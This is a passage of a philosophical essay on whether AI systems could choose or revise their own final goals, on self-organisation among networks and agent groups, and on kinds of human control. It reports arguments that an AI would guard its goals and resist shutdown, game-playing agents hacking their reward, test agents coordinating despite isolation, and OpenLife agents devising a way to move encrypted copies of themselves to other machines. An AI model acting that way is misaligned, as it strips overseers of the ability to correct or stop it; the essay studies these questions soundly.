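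These reasons also have exceptions. An agent with reliable advisers may not need much knowledge of its own, and Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva attaches itself permanently to a rock and then digests part of its own brain. But he thinks an agent's instrumental reason to preserve its final goals is in a sense even more fundamental than its reason to survive. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent anyone, including itself, from changing them.

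### Why an agent would keep the goal it has

Suppose a factory's AI system wants only to maximise the number of paperclips, and somebody suggests that it should want to restore wetlands instead. The system predicts these results:

| | Paperclips made | Hectares of wetland restored |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present goal | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Switch to the new goal | 20,000 | 500 |

If *U* is the quantity the system now wants to maximise and *V* is the proposed replacement, it will switch only if

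E[*U* | switch to *V*] > E[*U* | keep *U*],

where E stands for the expected amount. Here the comparison is between 20,000 paperclips and 1,000,000, so the system keeps its goal. After a switch it would have been glad of the decision, because it would then have cared about the 500 hectares. But it has to decide beforehand, when wetlands count for nothing.

The same rule can lead an AI to change its final goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines that a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and threatens to smash it and destroy every paperclip within reach unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Agreeing produces far more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal. An agent with a firm policy against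 giving in to blackmail might still refuse.

Bostrom lists four less dramatic cases. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or change its goals because others care what they are. If it already wants to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one, it might change its goals to become one. It might also delete part of a complicated goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. In each case the agent's old goals justify the change, so none of them shows an agent deciding from scratch what to value.

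The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could not see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, paperclips had never been its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". The argument is hard to refute partly because it counts any goal that an agent abandons on reflection as not final. It also applies only to strict maximisers, and an advanced AI system may not be one. Häggström concedes that his answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

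### Whether understanding the world could change a goal

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig calls this reasoning the *finality argument* and thinks it fails. His paper *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) starts with two objections that he admits are inconclusive. The first is that people sometimes abandon a political cause to which they have devoted their lives, so perhaps a machine could do something similar. Defenders of the argument reply that evolution gave people a jumble of competing motives, so most people never had a truly final goal to abandon. The second objection is that willingness to reconsider one's goals seems to be a mark of intelligence. Defenders reply that it may be a mark only of human intelligence.

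Totschnig mainly objects that the finality argument treats what an agent wants as separate from what it believes about the world. He thinks an agent's beliefs affect both what a goal means to it and whether it accepts that goal.

The point about meaning builds on *Superintelligence as superethical*, where Petersen (2016) asked whether an object still counts as a paperclip if the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into such objects, so that nobody could ever clip paper with it. A system that answered no would have a reason to leave some paper and people alone. A more precise definition would help, but Totschnig argues that it could never settle every case. Even the definition of the metre depends on the terms "light", "vacuum" and "second", which depend on physical theories that could turn out to be wrong.

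His comparison with obsolete science is probably the strongest part of the argument. Chemists once thought that things released a substance called phlogiston when they burned, but phlogiston does not exist. Once an agent with the goal of collecting phlogiston understood chemistry, it would expect to collect none, so *E*[*U*] would be zero for every option, including changing its goal. The finality argument would then give the agent no reason to keep its goal, and it would need some other basis for deciding what to do.

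Most reinterpretation is less drastic. Totschnig holds that an agent that reinterprets its goal as it learns is fully autonomous for all practical purposes, but that seems to overstate its freedom. A judge who reads a constitution in a way its drafters never expected has considerable power, but has not written a new constitution. Even so, a system that reinterprets its goal may be about as difficult to oversee as one that chooses a new goal, because in either case the wording of the original goal is a poor guide to what the system will do.

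Totschnig argues that a system with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are and would know that a goal has force only if some value or principle supports it. He therefore considers it "incontrovertible" that the system would not accept a goal merely because people had installed it. He expects the system to revise its original goal whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from the agent's own will.

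This does not follow so easily, because a system could know that people regard unsupported goals as pointless and still pursue one, just as someone can know that stamp collecting serves no higher purpose and keep doing it. Petersen calls the underlying difficulty *Hume's dilemma*, after the philosopher David Hume. If an agent changes its final goal because the goal falls short of some standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal, and if there was no such standard, the change was arbitrary. Totschnig needs to explain how an agent could have a reason to change its final goal without already having a deeper one.

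He concludes that we need not fear a machine that turns the world into paperclips, but that we also cannot hope for a superintelligence that reliably serves us. His argument supports the second conclusion better than the first, because if we cannot predict which goals a system will adopt, we cannot rule out harmful ones.

### Agents that do not simply maximise

The computer scientist Louise Dennis replied to Totschnig in the same journal with *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020). She agrees that AI systems could change their goals, but for a more practical reason, which is that she doubts they will all perfectly maximise a single quantity.

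In some branches of AI, a goal is a state of affairs that the system either has or has not brought about. "Enough paperclips" is such a goal, and once the system has reached it, it can pursue something else. Other systems have too little time to find the best action, so they take one that is good enough. If the factory's system accepted any plan expected to yield at least 15,000 paperclips, then switching to wetlands would qualify, because its expected yield is 20,000. The system might choose that plan just because it evaluated it first.

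A strict maximiser could also change its goal by mistake. It chooses actions using a model of the world, and Dennis points out that a perfect model would have to be as complex as the world itself. With an imperfect model, the system might take an action without predicting that it would alter its goal. Such a change would matter greatly to an overseer, but it would not be self-legislation, because the system would not have chosen the new goal.

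Dennis also questions whether an agent needs to change its final goal to be fully autonomous. She imagines a system whose highest goal is the good of humanity. It makes paperclips only until there are enough, then moves on to something more useful. Many people would call it autonomous, although its highest goal never changes. Totschnig would presumably disagree, as would anyone who defines autonomy as self-legislation, because the system is choosing means to an end that people gave it.

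This could still be a good design. Dennis describes proposals for separate rules or values that constrain how a system pursues its goals, including an "ethical governor" that can veto an autonomous weapon's targeting decisions. If people could specify their values accurately and make them permanent in the system, it might adopt and drop many goals without acting against those values. People would lose that guarantee if the system discovered its values for itself, as Totschnig expects.

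### Whether autonomy would make a machine ethical

Suppose a system did choose its own final goals. Some philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant think that it would have to choose ethically, and that people worry about autonomous machines because they confuse autonomy with independence. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argue for this in *AI Magazine* in four steps:

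1. An action is autonomous only if the agent's reasons can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. So an autonomous action cannot be unethical.

The first step is to separate actions, which are done for reasons, from other behaviour. A mosquito does not deliberate before it bites, so only chemistry and biology explain the bite. A hiccup also has causes and no reasons, but someone who holds their breath to stop the hiccups is acting for a reason, even if it's a poor one.

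The argument depends mostly on the third step, in which Hooker and Kim hold that a reason that justifies an action for one agent justifies it for everyone to whom the reason applies. Suppose you lie whenever it is convenient to deceive people. If everyone did so, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer deceive anyone. Your reason is therefore inconsistent with the assumption that everyone who has it acts on it. The test permits some lies. The office workers who told the Nazi police that they did not know where Anne Frank's family was hiding wanted to avoid giving the family away. They would have succeeded even if everyone in their position had lied and the police had believed none of them.

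Their second principle forbids an agent to interfere with other agents' ethical plans without consent. A robot may pull you out of the path of a car you have not seen, because you planned to cross the road if no car was coming. But it may not lock you in a cupboard to stop you from cheating on your taxes, because this would also prevent you from doing many harmless things.

Even if all of this is correct, it offers limited protection. An AI system that deceived people for convenience would fail the test, so Hooker and Kim would not call its behaviour autonomous action, but the people it deceived would be no better off. Hooker and Kim recognise that a machine can be independent without being autonomous in their sense, and recommend making sure the two go together. That would require engineers to build a machine that forms coherent reasons for everything it does, works out what would happen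 if everyone acted on them, and behaves accordingly. Hooker and Kim call this "extremely daunting", and note that the output of a neural network is a cause of a robot's behaviour rather than a reason for it.

It is also doubtful that coherence rules out cruelty. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. If everyone with his reasons did the same, there would be more suffering, which is what he wants. Hooker and Kim would object that he interferes with his victims' plans and therefore endorses the same treatment of himself, which they consider a contradiction. But Caligula could accept that another tyrant might torture him for the same reason. He would be accepting that his own plans might fail, which people can do without contradicting themselves.

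### Learning goals from other people

Petersen agrees that coherence alone may not be enough, but argues that it could lead a superintelligence to ethics by another route. Programmers cannot fully specify a complicated goal, so the system will have to learn what its goal is. He proposes that it learns by making its beliefs and goals fit together, which would avoid Hume's dilemma. Overall coherence is the standard for this learning, but it is too formal to count as a goal itself. People seem to do something similar when they start with a vague wish to be happy and gradually work out what that involves.

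Petersen next argues that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future self. He borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, in which a woman called Hortense is indifferent to future Tuesdays, like Parfit's man. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic, knowing that she will want to cancel when the day arrives. She might even hire thugs to drag her there. Street describes her as at war with herself.

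Software can copy itself and pass its goals to successors, so Petersen thinks an AI system would see no sharp line between its future self and a separate descendant. It should then see itself as a descendant too, whose goal came from its designers and, through them, from other people. If that goal were to make paperclips, understanding it would require considering why people want paperclips, and the system would learn to make useful ones. If it went on to reconcile everyone's goals in this way, Petersen says, it would be reasoning ethically.

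The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from knowing where a goal came from to caring what its source wanted. Children often know what their parents hoped for and decide to do something else. A system could also make its goals coherent by ignoring everyone else's, which would be much simpler than reconciling the goals of billions of people.

Petersen guesses, without calculating it, that there is about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. His case rests on roughly six claims. Even if each were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold would be only about 26% (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify in advance, such as maximising the number of objects made of a certain alloy in a certain shape. If such a goal could drive a superintelligence, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble".

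### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual argument for the danger of superintelligence relies on two different ideas of intelligence. Its first premise is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control of it, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. They argue that the first premise is about *general* intelligence, which includes every human cognitive ability, while the second is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to pursue a given goal. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. They accept that a merely instrumental AI could still do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

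Häggström discusses Müller and Cannon's example of a superintelligent system whose only goal is to win at Go. Many writers expect such a system to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon argue that if it can work this out, it should also be able to work out that killing everyone would be bad.

Häggström replies that an agent can consider a claim without accepting it, and that a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether the Go system would accept that "killing everyone would be bad" depends on what "bad" means. If it means "leads to fewer wins", the claim may be false. If it means "reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering", the system can accept the claim without being motivated by it. He concludes that such a system could reflect on its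 final goal, though how often it would do so is unclear, and that it would rarely change the goal except in situations like the ultimatum.

This largely answers the objection about two kinds of intelligence. A system could be better than any philosopher at ethical reasoning and use that ability only to predict or persuade people. It would then have general intelligence and still pursue a fixed goal, which is enough for the argument.

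The reply would fail if learning moral truths changed what an agent wanted. Häggström identifies three conditions for this: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that discovers them must act on them. He doubts that all three hold, but does not claim to have ruled it out. Even if they do, people might not be safe. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might convert human brains into something that produced pleasure more efficiently. In his 2014 book, Bostrom suggested a compromise for such a case: the superintelligence would use nearly all of the accessible universe to produce pleasure, but leave the Milky Way to us.

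Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* looks more closely at the third condition. *Moral internalists* believe that nobody can sincerely judge an action to be right without being at least somewhat motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, about 65% accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks that believers in objective moral truths are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

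More importantly, Dung argues that internalism would not protect anyone. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists do not deny that such a person could exist, but they say the professor's statements are not genuine moral judgements. A superintelligence could explain why killing is wrong and then kill everyone, and internalists would conclude that it had not really judged killing to be wrong. Like Hooker and Kim's definition of autonomy, internalism affects how we describe the machine but not what it does.

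Dung is less convincing against the philosopher Peter Railton, who cites evidence from psychopaths that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other. Dung replies that moral understanding does not guarantee moral motivation, which is enough to defend orthogonality as a claim about what is possible. But Railton suggests that systems may tend to develop intelligence and responsiveness to moral considerations together, and only evidence about how systems actually develop could settle whether they do.

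Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea of treating a system's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. If orthogonality is right, the path could end almost anywhere. If Häggström's three conditions hold, there may be only one possible endpoint. There could also be a moderate number of endpoints, each attracting the goals that start near it. In that case, designers could not choose any goal they liked, but they could try to start the system near a good endpoint.

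### What present systems can show

Developers train most leading AI systems, including commercial language models, partly by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn more of a reward they specify. Dung sees this as some support for orthogonality, since developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward unless the reward is too rare for it to learn from. Some systems trained on video games ended up moving in circles indefinitely because this earned more reward than playing as intended.

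Nobody wanted that behaviour, but people had specified the reward that produced it. So a strange or unwelcome goal is not evidence that a system chose it. Dung leaves open whether developers could train a system with all of a superintelligence's abilities using any reward they liked, and whether his reasoning applies to systems that learn in other ways. It is also uncertain how closely a system's goals match its reward. A system might learn a habit that earns reward during training and keep it after it stops earning reward.

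Consistent preferences would not show that a system had chosen its goals either. Suppose a language model prefers outcome A to B, B to C and A to C, however researchers phrase the question. They can represent its answers by scoring A as 3, B as 2 and C as 1, and with enough such answers they could estimate a whole utility function. This would be evidence that the model's preferences are consistent, but it would not show whether training had put them there or whether the model would act on them when given a task.

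What an agent does when it has no assigned task would be weak evidence that it can choose its own final goals. If it spent a week writing a novel that nobody had asked for, somebody would still have had to start it with an instruction, even if only to do as it liked, and its training would have made some responses to that instruction more likely than others. People who have nothing to do often pick up whatever is familiar, which reveals little about what they value most.

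Better evidence would come from a system that gave up an established goal even though this put it at a disadvantage, gave its reasons, and kept to the new goal when nobody rewarded it. Its developers would also have to rule out that training had given it a deeper standard that led it to make the change, which would be very hard. This might be just as hard to rule out in a person's case, since we usually revise our goals by standards we learned from someone else.

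## What self-organisation means in AI systems

*Self-organisation* occurs when local interactions between a system's parts produce ordered behaviour in the whole, with no central director. An AI system can therefore behave in an orderly way that nobody, including the system itself, chose. Boden counted behaviour that emerges in this way towards a system's autonomy. It poses a practical problem for an overseer who wants to change the behaviour, because there is no director to instruct.

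### Three rules that make a flock

The standard example is Boids, a program that the computer animator Craig Reynolds wrote in the 1980s to simulate flocking birds. Each simulated bird reacts only to the birds near it and follows three rules:

1. **Separation:** steer away from any neighbour that is too close.
2. **Alignment:** match the average direction and speed of your neighbours.
3. **Cohesion:** steer towards the average position of your neighbours.

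The program repeatedly adds up the adjustments that the rules call for. Take a bird with position *x* and velocity *v*, whose neighbours have average position *x̄* and average velocity *v̄*. In a simple version,

change in *v* = separation + *a*(*v̄* − *v*) + *c*(*x̄* − *x*),

where *a* and *c* set the strength of alignment and cohesion. Suppose the bird is flying east at 4 metres per second, and its neighbours are on average 10 metres ahead, flying east at 6. None is too close, so separation adds nothing. If *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, the bird speeds up by 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 metres per second. The birds around it then react to its new speed, and the adjustment spreads.

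Reynolds wrote rules for how each simulated bird moves, but no line of the program describes a flock or sets its flight path. Both result from the birds following the rules. Without the cohesion rule the birds would drift apart, and without the alignment rule they would mill about with no common direction.

Whether such a group has become more ordered depends partly on what the observer measures. Gershenson and Heylighen, in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, point out that when scattered, motionless agents gather into a swarm, their positions become more ordered but their velocities, which were all zero, become less so. They measure disorder by entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible state. We can illustrate their numerical example with a bird that sits in one of two trees, each with one high branch and one low branch. At first the bird has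 a 40% chance of being on each high branch and a 10% chance of being on each low one. Later the chance is 20% for each branch of the left tree and 30% for each branch of the right tree.

| What the observer records | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| Exact branch | 1.72 | 1.97 |
| Which tree | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| High or low | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Someone who records only the tree sees slightly more order, while the other two observers see less. Gershenson and Heylighen conclude that self-organisation is a way of looking at systems rather than a class of systems, and that almost any changing system qualifies under some description. They may be right, but then calling a group of AI agents self-organising conveys very little. A useful claim has to specify what became more ordered and what people had already fixed.

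### Why, strictly, no machine organises itself

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of the study of control in machines and animals, thought the usual idea of self-organisation was confused. His 1947 paper, *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*, asked whether a machine could follow fixed laws and still spontaneously change its own internal organisation. His 1962 paper, *Principles of the self-organizing system*, argued that it could not.

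Ashby used "organisation" to mean the rule that takes a machine from its present state to its next one. The statistician Cosma Shalizi summarises Ashby's argument that no machine can organise itself in his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*. A machine that organised itself would have to change its own rule. If the change depends on the machine's state, then a larger, unchanging rule already covered its behaviour before and after the change. If the change depends on an outside input, the machine did not organise *itself*. And if we count the source of that input as part of the machine, the enlarged machine again follows a single unchanging rule.

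A counter with a switch adds one at each step when the switch is up and subtracts one when it is down. A person who flips the switch changes the counter's rule from outside. If a mechanism instead flips the switch down when the count reaches ten and up when it reaches zero, someone watching only the count sees it climb to ten and then start to fall, apparently by itself. If *s* is the count and *k* the switch setting, the count follows *s* → *f*ₖ(*s*), which changes with *k*. But the count and the switch together follow a single fixed rule, (*s*, *k*) → (*f*ₖ(*s*), *g*(*s*, *k*)), where *g* gives the next switch setting.

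The solution is to specify where the system ends. *More on self-organisation varieties* quotes Ashby's proposal that a machine *S* coupled to another machine *x* can be self-organising "within the whole S+x". The counter reorganises itself as a part of the larger device. Ashby designed a machine called the homeostat along these lines. Jeffrey Goldstein explains in his introduction to Ashby's 1962 paper that when the homeostat's essential variables left their safe range, an upper level randomly reset the connections of the lower level. If the new connections worked, the machine survived, and if not, it expired. The upper level did the reorganising, although the lower level seemed to adapt by itself.

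Shalizi doubts that Ashby's definition captures what most people mean by self-organisation, and this seems right. People who call a flock self-organising mean that its pattern arose without a director, not that the birds changed their rules. Still, the argument is useful because claims about AI systems often switch between these two meanings.

A language model in ordinary use has fixed weights, so its rule does not change, however varied its answers are. During training the weights do change, because a procedure outside the network adjusts them:

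new *w* = *w* − *η* × (slope of the error at *w*),

where *w* is a weight and *η* sets the size of each step. Suppose a toy network has a single weight of 3 and its error is (*w* − 5)². The slope is 2(3 − 5) = −4, so with *η* = 0.1 the weight moves to 3.4, then to 3.72, and eventually settles near 5. If we draw the boundary around the network, something outside has reorganised it. If we include the training procedure and the data, one fixed rule has operated from start to finish, and the weights became ordered inside it.

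The term *selected self-organisation*, from Rocha's *Syntactic Autonomy* (1999), describes this mixture. Rocha describes self-organisation as the tendency of systems with many components to settle into stable patterns. It is selected when something external acts on the system to favour some patterns over others. One of his examples is an algorithm that selects a neural network's weights. People choose the data, the measure of error and when to stop, and the network's internal arrangement forms within those constraints.

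Oversight can become harder when an AI system takes over functions that used to lie outside it. If a model generated its own training tasks and graded its own answers, for example, people would have fewer places to intervene. Changing only the definition of what counts as part of the system does not affect who can intervene.

### Systems that make their own parts

Some biologists think that living things organise themselves in a stronger sense. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term *autopoiesis*, or self-production, in the 1970s for a network of processes that produces its own parts and the boundary that holds them together. Their theory is about how a system makes itself, whereas Ashby's is about the rules of its behaviour. In *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos warn that reading Ashby's framework into Maturana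 and Varela's leads to contradictions.

A cell is the usual example. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes how its processes depend on one another and together keep rebuilding it. Metabolism makes proteins, fats and other large molecules. The proteins fold into working shapes only in the carefully regulated fluid inside the cell. To regulate that fluid, the cell must move substances in and out through a membrane made of those same fats and proteins. A candle flame or a hurricane also maintains a pattern while matter and energy flow through it, but unlike a cell, it does not build the structures that sustain it.

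Jaeger uses autopoiesis to argue that present AI systems are not agents. An agent, he says, has goals of its own. A cell's goal is to keep rebuilding itself, because otherwise it dies, and nobody gave it that task. A bacterium that swims towards food is therefore acting on its own behalf. An algorithm doesn't make its own hardware, and it gets its instructions, data and objective from people. Someone can store it, delete it and reload it without affecting how well it works, so nothing is at stake for it. He concludes that an algorithm always acts on behalf of some real agent, and that larger models will not change this, because agency depends on how a system is organised, not on its size.

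He concedes that programs can imitate autopoiesis and that researchers have long been able to produce self-reproducing patterns in cellular automata. But he doubts any simulation could capture everything a living system can do. Computers keep software separate from hardware, while in a cell the genetic "software" helps build the machinery that reads it.

His description of today's systems is largely accurate. A language model does not manufacture the chips it runs on. The inference from self-production to having goals of one's own is more doubtful. A bacterium acts to survive because natural selection favoured ancestors that did so, much as training favours some behaviour in a network, and not because it chose to. Its goal arises from its own organisation, but it does not legislate for itself in the philosophers' sense, so self-production would not give an AI system that ability either.

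Other philosophers define agency without reference to life. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) define agents as systems whose actions and goals always depend on what they have individually learned and achieved, what they are able to do, and what their environment allows. A cat that has learned to push mugs off tables is an agent by this definition. The definition excludes single-celled organisms, including the bacterium that Jaeger treats as a clear case of agency, because how they react depends on their kind and not on their individual history. A machine could in principle qualify. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought the language models of 2024 did not yet do so, but suggested that a model with a long-term memory and suitable tools might.

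Who is right may not matter much for the question of control. A chess program is not alive and has nothing at stake, but it can still beat a human player. Jaeger allows that algorithms can have purposes and can select among tasks without direct human involvement, and that is enough for them to pursue a goal in ways people did not intend. A system with no need to survive could also resist being switched off so that it could finish its task, for the reasons Bostrom gave. Jaeger considers superintelligence an "unrealistic myth", but that is a claim about what algorithms will be able to do, and the absence of autopoiesis is at best indirect evidence for it.

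### Order that forms during training

The clearest cases of self-organisation in current AI are inside the networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small network that had learned to add numbers in clock arithmetic, where the count starts again after a fixed number (on a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). The network first memorised its training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly. The researchers found that it had come to represent numbers as positions on circles and to add them by combining rotations, a method nobody had programmed into it.

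Training is more centralised than a flock. Each bird responds to its neighbours, whereas a single measure of error drives the changes to every weight. Still, no one designed the circles. The features and pathways that circuit tracing finds in language models arise in the same way. People can change the data or the scoring to encourage different structures, but they cannot reliably dictate the result.

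### Order among agents

Populations of language-model agents are closer to flocks. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had agents play a naming game in populations of 24 to 200. In each round, two agents independently picked a name from a list, gaining points if their choices matched and losing points if they did not. Each agent had access only to its own recent rounds and was not told that it belonged to a larger population.

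After enough rounds, most of the population settled on one name. An agent that matched its partner had a reason to use the name again. Its next partner was then more likely to encounter and adopt that name, so small accidental leads grew. Accident doesn't fully explain which name won, because some populations strongly favoured particular names even when the agents showed no preference individually. An overseer who tested agents one at a time would miss this bias, since it would appear only when they interacted.

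The researchers also added agents that always used an alternative name. Once this committed minority was large enough, the whole population switched to that name. The size it needed differed considerably between models and depended on which name was already established.

A group can also look coordinated when it isn't. Suppose ten agents each name a number, want the total to be 90, and hear only whether it is too high or too low. If each says 10, the total is 100. On hearing "too high", they might all drop to 5, bringing the total to 50. They changed together only because they heard the same thing. If they were coordinating, some would keep their numbers while others lowered theirs.

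Christoph Riedl tested for this difference in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), using a guessing game of this kind in which the agents could not talk to one another. He measured whether the agents' combined behaviour contained information about what the group would do next that no single agent's behaviour contained. Groups with plain instructions showed some of this structure but little sign of working towards a shared aim. When he gave each agent a personality, the agents took on more stable and distinct roles. When he also told them to think about what the others might do, their choices began to complement one another. This suggests that having many agents is not enough to produce coordination, and that the wording of a prompt can produce it. The guessing game is much simpler than the work companies give to groups of agents. METR reported in August 2026 that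 test agents meant to be isolated from one another had coordinated in July.

### Agents that have to pay their way

Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious attempt to bring these ideas together in *OpenLife*, which they describe as a step towards artificial life in the real world. They ran six language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each agent had a long-term memory, could rewrite the files that described its identity, and paid for its own computation from a limited budget. An agent that ran out of money would be operationally dead.

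Some of what followed looks like self-organisation. The agents took on different social roles. One received the most messages, and another contacted others the most. After one agent exposed a fraudulent marketplace, the group shared the warning. They also built a system in which established agents vouch for one another's continuity by signing records of their memories. Over time, it became easier to tell the agents apart by what they wrote on their own initiative, but not by their conversation on the messaging service Discord. The six agents ran on four different language models, which may explain some of the differences between them.

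The growth in spontaneous activity is harder to interpret. Masumori and colleagues counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had sent one in the previous 15 minutes. The share of such messages rose steeply after late April, when the researchers deleted an instruction not to pursue self-preservation or independent goals and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". The researchers acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate emergent behaviour from the effects of this change. Because the agents had been told they were alive, the fact that they acted as though they were is weak evidence that the behaviour arose by itself.

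The agents did not support themselves either. None earned enough to keep running before its initial $600 ran out, so from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. In June a stranger bought one agent's book of essays for $5, the first income any of the agents had earned on its own initiative. People also created accounts, repaired failures and added software the agents had asked for. Masumori and colleagues do not claim that the agents are autopoietic or fully autonomous. The agents are not close to meeting Jaeger's standard, since they cannot make or even pay for the machines they depend on.

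### Self-improvement by script

People sometimes call a system self-organising even though engineers wrote the procedure for improving it. *From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, 2024) reviews several such procedures. In one, a model answers a question, criticises its answer and writes a better one. In another, called Reflexion, an agent evaluates its attempts and stores the lessons in a long-term memory. In a third, a model grades its own outputs and trains on those it graded highest.

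These loops can improve performance, though Nisioti and colleagues note that training a model on its own outputs has sometimes made it worse. An engineer decided what the loop would change, when it would run and what would count as better. The steps therefore follow a script, though what the model learns may surprise everyone. The model is like a student who follows a study plan unsupervised, marking their own homework with an answer sheet and repeating the questions they got wrong.

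OpenLife contains both kinds of order. The researchers designed the processes that prune each agent's memory and propose edits to its identity file, but not the system of mutual signatures. That system would be much less interesting if the agents had produced it by following a written procedure for building trust.

### Steering without a leader

A self-organised system has no single place where an instruction can change the behaviour of the whole. Shutting down one agent may do little to a convention that two hundred others still follow. An overseer used to correcting one system by changing its prompt would need other methods.

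Such methods exist because the order depends on the local rules and the surroundings, and people can often change both. In Boids, a programmer can break up the flock by setting cohesion to zero, without steering any individual bird. Nobody can rewrite the rules that starlings follow, but airports discourage flocks by managing the grass where birds feed. Governments reduce smoking by taxing cigarettes, although no one person sets the price in every shop. When the first OpenLife agent was spending most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep, the researchers lengthened the interval between its wake-ups. After the $15 allowance began, the number of messages fell, though the share that was spontaneous stayed high.

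This kind of control is less exact than giving an order. People have to know how changing the rules will affect the whole group, and with language-model agents they may be able to find out only by running the group and watching it. In the naming game, a committed minority can also redirect a population, and that minority may not be working for the overseer. Gershenson and Heylighen recommend self-organising designs for problems such as traffic control, where nobody can foresee every situation, but the same unpredictability makes it harder to rule out a harmful result in advance.

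Self-organisation does not imply loss of control. People lose control if they can no longer change the system's rules or surroundings, or can no longer tell what a change would do. Today's agents all need computers that somebody owns, so overseers can stop an entire group at once, and the OpenLife researchers could halt any of theirs. But the researchers also let the agents set their own wake-up intervals, and the agents devised a protocol for moving an encrypted copy of an agent to another machine if the others agreed that its host had died. If agents could do this without permission, on machines their overseers did not control, switching off the original computers would no longer be enough to stop them.

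## What control means, and whether mathematics rules it out

Switching off the computers that a group of agents runs on is a crude form of control. Most people who worry about superintelligence want more control than that, but they disagree about how much more. Some arguments that control is impossible apply only to the strictest forms of control.

### Four ways to stop a car

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" He uses the car's response to distinguish four kinds of control:

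| Kind of control | What the car does | What decides where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of the highway | The passenger's literal words |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder | The passenger's words and the car's common sense |
| Aligned | Pulls in at the next rest stop, because the passenger probably wants a toilet | The car's guess about what the passenger wants |
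| Delegated | Stops at the gym without waiting for an order, because it believes a workout would do the passenger good | The car's view of what is good for the passenger |

The passenger decides less with each row, and Yampolskiy accepts that the AI is in charge under delegated control. He argues that every option sacrifices some safety or some control, so humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both".

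He is right about the extremes, since a car cannot obey every order and also protect its passenger from the foolish ones. But people rarely want the same kind of control over everything. Train passengers can't set the speed, but on many trains any of them can pull an emergency brake. An AI's overseer might similarly want explicit control over stopping it, and implicit or aligned control over everything else.

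Who has control also matters. Yampolskiy points out that the person in charge may give malicious orders, so human control does not by itself keep anyone safe. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from many countries, treats loss of control as a separate problem. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, loss of control covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, which might happen if they became able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. By this definition, a superintelligence that obeyed a dictator would still be under control.

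Debates about autonomous weapons produced a more demanding idea, *meaningful human control*. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions for it. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the *tracing* condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating it who properly understands both the system and their own moral role.

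A car that obeys its passenger by stopping dead on the highway fails the tracking condition because it ignores the traffic behind it. Having a person "in the loop" is not enough either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an operator who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. This operator is part of the process but has too little information to influence it sensibly. Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action, so a highly autonomous system could meet both. The tracing condition looks harder to satisfy for a superintelligence. If nobody involved knew what the system was capable of, nobody could fairly answer for what it did, even if many people had formally approved it.

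### An order that nobody can obey

Yampolskiy offers a short proof that complete explicit control is impossible. In his example, a system receives the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has not followed the order. He models the order on the sentence "This sentence is false" and distinguishes it from an order such as "Draw a four-sided triangle", which is merely impossible to carry out.

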